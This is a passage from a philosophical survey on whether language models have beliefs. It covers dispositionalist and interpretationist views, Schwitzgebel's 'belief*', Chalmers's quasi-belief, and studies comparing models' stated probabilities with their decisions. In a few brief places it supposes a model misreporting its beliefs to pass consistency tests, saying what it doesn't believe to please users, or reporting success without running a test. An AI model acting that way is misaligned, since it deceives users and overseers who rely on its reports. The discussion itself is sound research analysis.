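Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. She reasons from this, keeps her other claims consistent with it and relies on it in every part of the case, but she may not believe it. A representation of something a model merely accepts could therefore meet all four conditions. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when the practical stakes change, while acceptance can change with them. We could therefore check whether the barrister still treats her client as innocent when she leaves the court, or when something else depends on it.

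Researchers could also vary the stakes and the evidence for a model, taking a probe reading each time. Friedman and Duede think designing suitable data for this would be a research project in itself. Their argument shows that one reading in one context isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the extra evidence must all come from behaviour. A probe might reveal that a model has stopped treating something as true before its output changes.

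The condition of use is harder to separate from behaviour. A model uses a representation if changing the representation would change the output in a suitable way. This is a conditional claim, which researchers test by changing the activations and observing the output. The definition of representationalism is also conditional, because an item "plays the belief role" only if it would lead to certain inferences and actions in certain conditions. Both sides therefore need dispositions, but representationalists also make the substantial claim that one identifiable state lies behind the whole pattern. A look-up table that gives the same replies as a language model has no such state, because its rows are all independent.

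The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious programme in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, and not only by the concepts active in them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having this as a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals, probabilities and other attitudes. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he includes "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have.

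Chalmers compares this with Lewis's 1974 task of working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour. Friedman and Duede's criticism has less force against a programme like Lewis's, because the physical facts include both Karl's behaviour and what is inside him.

A truth probe provides much less information than a thought log would. The researcher has to supply the sentence, so the probe can show how the model classifies "Paris is in France" but not whether the model was thinking about Paris. Chalmers also places a network's standing beliefs in its weights, and prefers to call the states in its activations judgements. If he is right, a probe detects a judgement prompted by the researcher's sentence. To find out whether the model has the standing belief, researchers have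 to test whether it would make the same judgement in many other contexts, which is also the test a dispositionalist would recommend.

In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could one day point to the very structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. The truth directions found so far in language models aren't structures of that kind. They separate statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false, but the same direction applies to statements about Paris and statements about penguins, so it doesn't identify any particular belief.

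## What would a language model have to do to count as believing something?

Dispositionalists hold that a language model believes something if it has the right pattern of dispositions, but they disagree about what belongs in the pattern. Narrow dispositionalism counts only dispositions to behave and to draw conclusions, while wide dispositionalism, which Schwitzgebel defends, adds dispositions to have conscious experiences. The choice between them rarely matters for people, because someone who acts and reasons as if the ice were thin would normally also feel surprised if it held a lorry. But it may determine whether a system that only produces text can count as believing anything.

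### The narrow view and the wide view

Even on the narrow view, we have to decide what counts as behaviour. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel points out that if belief requires dispositions to move about in the world that people share, a robot could have beliefs but a text-only model never could. If dispositions to use language are enough, the model could have beliefs too.

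The second option seems more reasonable. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who can act only by producing text, and see no reason to deny that this person has beliefs. A critic could answer that something prevents the person from moving, which excuses the missing behaviour, whereas a model never had a body. But we can still ask what a model would do if engineers connected it to one. Google's PaLM-E, for example, combined a language model with a robotic arm, which could pick out a bag of crisps from other objects when a user asked for it.

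The narrow view makes belief fairly easy to have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Marcus's or Stalnaker's definition, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs, as long as it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many philosophical views rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs too, so having beliefs may not be much of an achievement. Some readers will still reject those definitions because they allow such a simple program to have beliefs.

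On the wide view, a model that feels nothing is at best in between believing and not believing, however good its answers are. Schwitzgebel defends this view by asking why we care what other people believe. If you wonder whether a friend thinks plaid dungarees are hideous, you want to know both whether she would wear a pair and what she silently thinks of your new boyfriend, who wears them every day. Suppose she avoids and criticises them, but the sight of them secretly delights her, or makes her hear a trumpet and feel nothing else. We would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous.

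This example shows that having the wrong experiences can count against a belief, but not that having no experiences does. Schwitzgebel accepts that people would probably disagree about whether a "zombie", a philosopher's term for a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would quietly assume they were conscious, as we do with Rudolfo the tax lawyer. The two sides seem to want the word "belief" for different purposes. The narrow view is enough for predicting what someone will do, but not for knowing what it is like to be them.

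The wide view has a practical drawback, which Schwitzgebel acknowledges. If belief requires consciousness, nobody will be able to settle whether machines believe anything, even though people will still need to predict what machines will do. Most scientists and most of the public think that AI systems aren't yet conscious in any meaningful way, but he expects that agreement to break down without a new one replacing it, because every test for consciousness relies on assumptions that somebody can reasonably reject.

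### Five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel therefore introduces the term "belief*", pronounced "belief-star". A system has a belief* that P if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behavioural ones. Saying that a system has a belief* leaves open whether it is conscious. He lists five conditions for a language model, and his examples include the familiar fact that Paris is the capital of France and the more obscure one that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

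| What the model must do | A test with Paris | A test with cobalt |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently output P, or something similar, when someone asks about P | Ask for the capital of France, in several wordings. | Ask which element is two to the right of manganese. |
| Frequently output P when it is relevant to something else | Ask why so many French ministries are in Paris. | Ask why a cobalt atom has two more protons than a manganese atom. |
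| Rarely deny P, claim not to know it, or deny what plainly follows from it | See whether it ever calls Lyon the capital. | See whether it ever puts cobalt next to manganese. |
| Commonly draw conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing | Ask for a poem about the river that runs through the French capital. | Ask for a program that prints the atomic numbers of both elements. |
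| Keep these dispositions fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P | Insist, without giving a reason, that the capital is Lyon. | Ask "Are you sure?" |

The first condition sets no threshold for "consistently". Schwitzgebel leaves the terms imprecise on purpose, just as "hot-tempered" is imprecise when we describe a person. But together the conditions require more than a good score on one question. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of five related questions correctly will get all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

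The third condition has "rarely" rather than "never" to allow for masks. A model that calls Lyon the capital of France in an alternative-history novel hasn't lost its belief* that Paris is. The condition also covers "I don't know", since a model that named Paris in one conversation and said it didn't know in the next would be a poor candidate for the belief*.

Under the fourth condition, the model can either print the conclusion or enter a state that makes it more likely to print the conclusion later. For example, a model asked for a poem doesn't have to begin by stating that the Seine runs through the capital, as long as it puts the right river in the poem. This condition comes closest to requiring an inner state, but we still identify that state by its effects on later text.

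Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of early 2025 generally didn't meet the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles over eggs, sometimes eggs over waffles, and sometimes declined to choose. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese. It first answered iron, then calculated that the atomic number must be 27 but still called the element iron. Finally it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

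That reply fails the third condition within a few lines. The model had every fact it needed, and its last sentence was correct, but on other occasions it gave the wrong answer. Schwitzgebel thought it probably lacked the belief* about cobalt. He found that models were stable about Paris and used the fact well in inferences, which was probably enough for belief*.

The cobalt example is out of date. Current models solve far harder problems in science and mathematics, and many reason at length before answering, so a contradiction on such a simple question would be surprising. The boundary between a model's beliefs* and what Schwitzgebel calls its "wobbly responding" has presumably moved to more obscure subjects.

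The conditions also don't settle whether a model believes an answer it can reach only by reasoning. Suppose a model gets the cobalt question right every time, but only by writing out the elements and counting along them. If an operator makes it answer at once, its answer is often "iron". A representationalist would say that the model has stored the order of the elements and infers the rest. Schwitzgebel would say that whether it believes the answer depends on why we are asking, as he did about the child who had read about the Pilgrims. A pupil checking homework needs less from the model than an engineer whose software will call it thousands of times without letting it reason.

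### Can a model be obliged to change its mind?

The fifth condition allows for new evidence, and some philosophers think that responding to evidence is more than one condition among five. Grace Helton argued in 2018 that people who can't change what they believe don't really believe it. Goldstein and Levinstein set out her argument in two premises:

1. You believe something only if you are obliged to change your mind when you get strong evidence against it.
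2. You are obliged to do something only if you are able to do it.

It follows that a model has beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong evidence. Developers usually fix a model's weights after training, so the model might then seem unable to change any of its beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from their context. A model often does a task better after a user gives it a few examples, and a 2021 study of the early model GPT-2 found that this learning resembled how an ideal reasoner would update on evidence. So a model can change its answer within a conversation, and people forget things too.

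But the change lasts only until the conversation ends. Suppose France moved its capital to Lyon and a user pasted the official announcement into a conversation. The model might answer "Lyon" for the rest of that conversation, but it would answer "Paris" again in the next one. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that on Helton's argument, a model could have occurrent beliefs, which exist in its activations and respond to evidence, without having standing beliefs in its weights. This would be an odd result for a dispositionalist, who thinks standing beliefs are the basic kind.

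A dispositionalist can hold that a language model has beliefs even if it can't retain what it learns from its context. The weights that dispose the model to output "Paris" when asked for the capital of France also dispose it to output "Lyon" when its context contains good evidence that the capital has moved there. The model therefore has a standing disposition to respond to evidence, although it can't retain the result. Similarly, people with severe amnesia can change their minds after reading a newspaper and then forget what they read, but we don't conclude that they never believed anything.

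A stricter version of the objection is that a model can't have obligations at all, because only a responsible agent can. By the first premise, the model would have no beliefs, however well it responded to evidence. That premise seems too strong. A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a car apparently believes that its owner is home, but it has no duty to weigh the evidence. The dog can still be wrong, and so can a model. Being open to error isn't enough for belief, since a thermometer can be wrong too, but the dog also responds to new evidence when it stops waiting at the door after a stranger gets out of the car.

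### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationism, which owes most to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, starts from the work that beliefs do in explaining what people do. Lederman and Mahowald define it like this:

A system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them.

For Dennett, if we can reliably predict what a system will do by assuming that it wants and believes certain things and acts sensibly on them, then it really is a believer, "in the fullest sense of the word". Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what a speaker believes.

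Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation of behaviour by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply but predicts almost nothing, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall. If we say that a woman bought coffee because she wanted some, we can predict that she won't want more after three cups and may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

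They apply the same test to language models. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model answers that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. An explanation based on the model's training text and weights would be correct but far too complicated to use. Saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history, and has some general beliefs about such people, is much easier and still predicts most of what the model will say.

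Attributing beliefs to a model can be useful even when the model makes some mistakes. If it makes up a claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would stop being useful, and if this happened with every subject, an interpretationist would deny that it had any beliefs.

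Interpretationists and narrow dispositionalists usually agree about which systems have beliefs, since both look at what a system does and would do, but their reasons can differ. A dispositionalist would say that ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, lacks most of a believer's dispositions. Lederman and Mahowald say that even if ELIZA fooled somebody for an hour, a description of its stock replies would predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it would.

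For an interpretationist, whether something has beliefs depends partly on what other explanations of its behavior there are. Suppose engineers discovered a short, simple rule that predicted everything a certain model would print. The model's dispositions would be the same, so a dispositionalist would have no reason to reconsider whether it had beliefs. An interpretationist might, because attributing beliefs to the model would no longer be the easiest way to predict it. Dennett uses a similar comparison to deny that thermometers have beliefs, since we can explain them just as well by treating them as simple instruments. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that research on how language models work internally will produce such a rule, because its explanations are usually very complex themselves.

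The definition can also be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, having beliefs consists in being interpretable in this way. On the weaker reading, a system has beliefs if and only if it is interpretable in this way, but something else might explain why. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the weaker reading, which is enough to show that language agents have beliefs if interpretationism is true.

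Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about language models. They think models have internal representations of the world, but they aren't sure that models act in the organised way that interpretationism requires. Some of the best evidence that models do comes from coding agents, which divide a large task into parts, write programs across many files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. The agent's beliefs about the code would naturally explain this behaviour. As reasons for doubt, Goldstein and Levinstein mention that users set the agents' goals, that agents start each session with no memory of the last, and that training, system prompts and user instructions may produce a patchwork of competing tendencies.

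The first two points aren't very strong. An employee still has beliefs when her employer sets her tasks, and some agents, such as those in Smallville, keep a memory between sessions. The patchwork is more serious, and so is the related problem of instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider perhaps the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a small change of wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to explain all its behaviour by a single set of beliefs and goals.

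They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so differences between conversations wouldn't make any of them inconsistent. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them all. But if we can explain any inconsistency as a lie, no behaviour would count against the claim that a model has stable beliefs. The second reply therefore helps only if we can predict when the model will say something it doesn't believe, as the MASK benchmark tries to do by applying pressure.

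### Quasi-belief

Many researchers want to talk about what a model takes to be true without first settling what belief is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as the behaviour of something that believes p. He defines quasi-desire in the same way.

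Interpretationists say this about belief, but Chalmers offers it only as the definition of a new word, so it can't be wrong as a theory of belief. Saying that a model quasi-believes something doesn't imply that it falls short of really believing it. People have quasi-beliefs too, and these normally go with real beliefs. The word lets us postpone the question of whether the same is true of models.

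Quasi-beliefs still help with prediction. If a coding agent quasi-believes that its program will run on Windows, and quasi-desires that the program should work, we can expect it to use Windows commands. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to its experiments and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The definition needs the word "appropriate" because, as we saw with Otto and his umbrella, a strange enough set of desires makes almost any belief fit what someone does. The method therefore has to exclude strange interpretations. Instability is another problem, since a system whose behaviour made no sense would have no quasi-beliefs. Chalmers answers that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, so a model may have quasi-beliefs about geography and none about whether waffles are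 better than eggs.

| View or term | What it requires | A model that has the whole outward pattern and feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | The behavioural and cognitive dispositions that go with believing p | Believes p |
| Wide dispositionalism | Those dispositions, and dispositions to have the right experiences | Is in between |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that the belief that p helps to explain well | Believes p, unless a rival explanation is better |
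| Belief* | The same dispositions as narrow dispositionalism | Has the belief*, whatever we say about belief |
| Quasi-belief | Behaviour that we can appropriately interpret as that of someone who believes p | Has the quasi-belief, and may or may not believe p |

### A world that can correct it

On all of these views, a model could count as a believer, or at least something close to one, because of how its outputs fit together. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks belief also requires contact with a world that can show the believer to be wrong.

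Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares a man called Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Alice asks each of them which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". Bob could check his answer by travelling there, looking at a map, asking somebody who knows or arguing it out with friends, but BOT can do none of these things. Its network computes which words are likely to come next, and does so in the same way for a fact, such as who first walked on the Moon, as for fiction, such as where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. Shanahan allows that a network contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

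He also claimed that none of the mechanisms a network uses to predict words can be sensitive to whether the words are true. That now looks too strong, because probes can separate true statements from false ones in the activations of many models, and in some experiments changing those activations changed whether a model stood by its answers. Shanahan could reply that the models learned this difference from text and have no way to check it. His objection concerns whether a system can test anything it says, rather than any one fact, since Bob probably learned about Burundi from a book himself.

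Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection, that a system trained only on text can't represent the world because it has never perceived it. They point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the network, so the network has an indirect causal connection to cats. A capable enough system might also work out what kind of world would produce the text it receives, much as scientists infer the existence of particles they can't see.

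Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that a network can learn about something it has never perceived. Othello is an easy case, though, because a list of moves determines the position, while text about the world is full of gaps and mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show that the model could discover an error in its representation of the board.

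Shanahan (2024) later explained, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, that he had never meant to deny that a machine could have beliefs. He was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he says it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A person who is asked whether a pot over there is full of water can walk across and look, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate step by step, as developers let a system see images, then fetch web pages or run programs, and finally control a robot or a character in a simulated world.

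On this view, many present systems come much closer to believing things than BOT does. A coding agent may write that a function works, run a test, read the error message and then repair the function. It makes the repair because of the test result, which doesn't depend on which words are likely. Tools also let a model check the position of cobalt instead of relying on what it learned in training.

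In Schwitzgebel's example, a nursing robot puts a patient's pills in the second drawer, and somebody moves them while it is out of the room. When the pills are due, the robot goes to that drawer, finds it empty, asks whether anyone has moved the pills and starts searching. We can explain why it went to the wrong drawer by saying that it thought the pills were still there. It can be wrong about where the pills are, and it can find this out by looking. Psychologists use tests of this kind to find out whether young children understand that people can have false beliefs.

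The objection therefore remains fairly strong against a network that only predicts text, but weakens as a system gains ways to find out that it is mistaken. The system also has to use them, since an agent that could run a test but reported success without running it would lack part of what Shanahan means by engaging with the world.

### Are people only projecting?

When people say that a phone "thinks" they are in the car park, they don't mean it literally. Perhaps saying that a chatbot "thinks" something is also a figure of speech, but people forget this because chatbots are so fluent. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "deflationism" for the view that all such talk about language models is misplaced, and examines two ways of defending it.

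One defence is that models fail in ways that real thinkers would not. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect she has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning but think people apply it too quickly. For instance, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" largely because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, so the mistake was more like one caused by poor eyesight than by poor reasoning.

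People also make odd mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the question should have said Noah. Some early models did the same. Nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs about the Bible, so a single strange failure shouldn't show that a model has none either. But a widespread pattern of failures could count strongly against a belief, as Grzankowski and colleagues agree.

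They also point out that we can't say which failures matter until we know what belief requires. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. A machine that never felt this discomfort would have no beliefs if the discomfort is part of belief itself, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory may imply, but it could still have beliefs if the discomfort only accompanies belief in humans.

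The other defence is that a model's training or calculations explain its behaviour, so beliefs are unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if such explanations compete with explanations that cite beliefs. Both a woman's neurons and her belief about the ice can explain why she walks round a pond. They add that "it predicts the next token" fits anything a model could print, so it doesn't help us predict which answer the model will give.

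They do accept this defence in one case. If a model says that it is in pain, its training on human descriptions of pain probably explains the statement completely, without the model being in pain. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that writes "I firmly believe that Paris is the capital of France." People often write such sentences, and a model trained on their text will copy the style. Whether the model directs a traveller to Paris when they want to visit the French capital is better evidence of whether it believes this.

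Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may attribute beliefs and desires to models with some caution, because on some plausible theories such states don't require much. They are more reluctant to attribute consciousness. They also treat people's widespread habit of describing models as having beliefs and desires as some evidence about what "belief" means, though we might have to discard it. This evidence seems rather weak, since people also described ELIZA this way, and developers train chatbots to be pleasant to talk to. Even if the habit is projection, it isn't necessarily mistaken, because people also project their own way of thinking onto other people and are usually right.

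Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a general defence of the view that AI systems have minds, though they take no position on whether the systems are conscious. They start from what models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue from these abilities that models have beliefs and desires. Most philosophers instead start with a theory of belief and ask whether models satisfy it.

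The argument has some force, because we ordinarily take an answer to express what the speaker thinks, and because people may be more certain that ChatGPT answers questions than they are of any philosophical theory. But a sceptic could reply that models only answer* questions, and that answering* doesn't require belief. The asterisk again sets consciousness aside, as it does when Schwitzgebel writes that a model may "say" or only "say*" something. Cappelen and Dever would then need to show that models answer questions in the full sense, and it is hard to see how they could do this without relying on some view about what a speaker has to be like.

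## Do a model's statements and decisions fit a single belief?

The strongest models' statements and decisions mostly fit a single belief, at least when the belief concerns one yes-or-no question. In experiments from 2026, researchers could predict most of a model's decisions from the probabilities it stated about the same cases, and could predict those probabilities from its decisions. Weaker models were much less consistent. Other studies have found models that bet against their own estimates, break the rules of probability or name the wrong reason for a choice.

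### Why models are easier to test than people

Suppose two hypothetical statements are true of the woman by the frozen pond: if her son asked how likely the ice was to break, she would say "very likely", and if she had to get to the other side, she would walk round. It is hard to test both, since once her son has asked, she might walk round only because he reminded her of the ice or because she wants to act in line with her answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next. An experimenter could question half of a large group and watch the other half, but comparing the averages wouldn't show what any one person would have done.

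Language models avoid this problem. A researcher can describe the pond to one instance and ask for a probability, then give the same description to a second instance and ask for a route. Both have the same weights, and neither has seen the other's question, so the second can't be trying to match the first one's answer. The researcher can also repeat each question many times. If the model would choose the longer route with probability p, the share of n runs in which it does so will typically be off by about

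√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a probability of 0.7, that is about 0.05 after 100 runs and 0.005 after 10,000.

A model can't collect the winnings from a bet, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out, so it is harder to give a model a reason to answer carefully. Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for tests that don't assume the model wants anything in particular.

### Two tests of a stated probability

The method needs cases where the researchers know the truth and the model doesn't. Let θ be 1 if a patient has a disease and 0 if not. The model reads evidence about the patient and states a probability p that the patient has the disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same evidence and chooses an action a, such as diagnosing the disease.

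The sufficiency test requires that once we know the stated probability, the action tells us nothing more about the truth:

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 30% of the diagnosed patients and 30% of the others are ill, the model passes the test. If 45% of the diagnosed patients are ill but only 20% of the others, it fails, because something in the evidence affected its decisions without affecting the probability it stated. Yamin and colleagues say that such an agent must "know more than they say". The model would still pass if 60% of both groups were ill, because the test doesn't require the stated probability to be accurate.

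The monotonicity test requires that the model's choices shift steadily as the stated probability rises. With only two actions, this means that a higher probability should never make a diagnosis less likely. But the models could also decline to decide, and a sensible agent might do this often at middling probabilities and seldom at very high or low ones. The test therefore gives each action a number dₐ for how much more worthwhile it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. For any two stated probabilities p < p′, it requires

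Σₐ P(a | p) × dₐ ≤ Σₐ P(a | p′) × dₐ

For example, d could be 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for declining and 1 for "ill". At a stated probability of 0.1, a model answers "healthy" 80% of the time and declines 20% of the time, so the sum is 0.1. At 0.5, it declines 60% of the time and gives each answer 20% of the time, so the sum is 0.5. At 0.9, it answers "ill" 80% of the time and declines 20% of the time, so the sum is 0.9. Declining becomes more common and then less common, but the sum keeps rising, so the model passes. The researchers don't need to know the right values of d, because a model passes if at least one set of values works, as long as the values aren't all the same.

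A model has to pass both tests. A model that stated random probabilities and chose random actions would pass the sufficiency test, because neither would be related to the disease. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent who believes the probabilities it states. The agent can want almost anything, as long as its wants depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If its wants could also depend on the evidence, any behaviour would fit some such agent. For example, the agent might like diagnosing men over seventy, much as Otto might want his plants to die.

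The tests can't detect a model that consistently understates its probabilities. Suppose it always states half the probability it uses to make decisions. The stated number still carries all the information in the one it uses, and its choices still shift with the stated number. The model would look like an agent that believes what it states but is unusually worried about missing the disease. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could pass the tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

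### Results from four medical tasks

The researchers ran the tests on DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. There were four tasks, with 200 patients in each and five repetitions of each question:

- Heart disease, using hospital records that included electrocardiograms.
- Diabetes or prediabetes, using a large American telephone survey.
- Fever in children, using a statistical model built by a specialist in child medicine.
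- Colic in crying babies, using another model by the same specialist.

No model fully passed the sufficiency test on any task. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted which patients were ill, once from the stated probability alone and once from the probability together with the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the prediction error, and on how many tasks the model's choices clearly shifted in the right direction as its stated probability rose.

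| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Tasks with a clear shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Llama on fever was the only one of the 16 combinations of model and task that clearly violated monotonicity. In the remaining six, the choices may not have shifted. No model showed a clear shift on diabetes.

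Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This seems fair for three of the tasks, but not for heart disease, where adding the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek R1. Llama's high average comes largely from diabetes, where the reduction was about 30%, compared with less than 1% on each of the other tasks. So how well a model's stated probability sums up what guides its decisions depends on the task as well as the model.

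### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, who also worked on the medical study, tried a more demanding approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single number, z, could account for sixteen different answers about the same case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that something is true. They couldn't observe z directly, so they inferred it from the answers.

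They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease. The model reads a profile of an American patient and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man of normal weight without diabetes or high blood pressure.
- Werewolf. In this party game, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model reads the transcript of a game as one of the other players saw it, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf.
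- Social science. The model reads about the two conditions of a survey experiment and judges whether the first produced a higher average answer. In one experiment, people read about either rising share prices or a mobile phone network, then rated how blue-collar workers had fared.

One of the sixteen questions asked for a probability as a number. Two others offered five options, either ranges of probability or phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked only for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve specified how to weigh the risks and then asked for a decision. Every question included an instruction to reason before answering.

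For the thirteen decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed a logistic choice rule:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q))

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case, while z differs between cases but is the same for all sixteen questions. β has to be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If t is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", we can write the same rule in terms of odds:

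P(yes)/P(no) = [(z/(1 − z)) ÷ (t/(1 − t))]^β

Suppose t is 0.2. If β is 4, the model will recommend screening about 90% of the time for a patient with a z of 0.3, and about 4% of the time for one with a z of 0.1. If β is 1, the figures are 63% and 31%. With a large β, the model therefore acts almost as if it were applying a strict threshold. Under the rule, the probabilities stated in answer to the numerical question scatter around z itself.

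The simplicity of the rule matters because a single number can encode anything if we can read it any way we like. We could use the first thirteen digits of z to record thirteen unrelated decisions, and z would then "predict" even chaotic behaviour. A rule in which "yes" always becomes more likely as z rises can't do this.

The researchers tested the rule in three steps:

1. They used about 80% of the cases to choose the values of α and β for each question.
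2. For each remaining case, they worked out the likely values of z from some of the model's answers.
3. They used those values to predict the answers they had held back.

In one version they predicted the thirteen decisions from the three answers about probability, and in another they did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow z, but only loosely, while the strongest models came close to applying a threshold.

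In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the rule to two domains and two ways of presenting a decision, then applied it to a third domain and a third way of presenting one. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. Ryle would have called the strong models' z an inference ticket, because it lets someone who has seen a few answers about a patient infer what the model will recommend under instructions that nobody has tried.

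The researchers also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and allowing more flexible curves. Neither improved the predictions noticeably, which supports treating the answers as expressions of a single degree of belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. This is encouraging for methods like the MASK benchmark, which infer a model's beliefs from its answers to neutral questions.

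### Three ways to ask for the same decision

Twelve of the questions came in matched sets of three, and each set used a number r, which was 2, 4, 9 or 19. In one question the model had to apply a probability threshold of 1/(r + 1), in another it had to consider a bet at r to 1, and in the third it had to treat missing the disease as r times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The table shows all three questions for an r of 4 and a patient whose probability of kidney disease is 25%.

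| What the model reads | Calculation | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. | 25% is more than 20%. | Screen |
| The bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. | 4 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25, a gain | Accept |
| Missing the disease costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient. | Not screening costs 4 × 0.25 = 1 on average, and screening costs 0.75. | Screen |

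The bet is worth taking when rz − (1 − z) > 0, and screening is cheaper on average when 1 − z < rz. For any r, both conditions are equivalent to z > 1/(r + 1).

A framing effect occurs when different wordings of the same decision lead to different choices. Suppose a model's actual threshold is 20% when the instruction states a threshold, but 40% when the instruction describes a bet. The model would then screen the patient in the table but turn down the bet.

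The weaker models showed effects of this kind, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose actual thresholds were close to the ones in the instructions. Smolin and Wilder compared Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra in detail, and the thresholds were more accurate in each successive model.

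Weaker models may still have degrees of belief. Their answers under all three framings rose and fell together, so the same hidden number could explain them even though the models didn't convert it correctly into the threshold they were given. Turning down bets might also reflect caution about risk. A person who refuses to gamble on a horse may still be quite sure it will win, and we would learn more about her belief from what she said about the horse or how she trained it.

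### Models that bet against themselves

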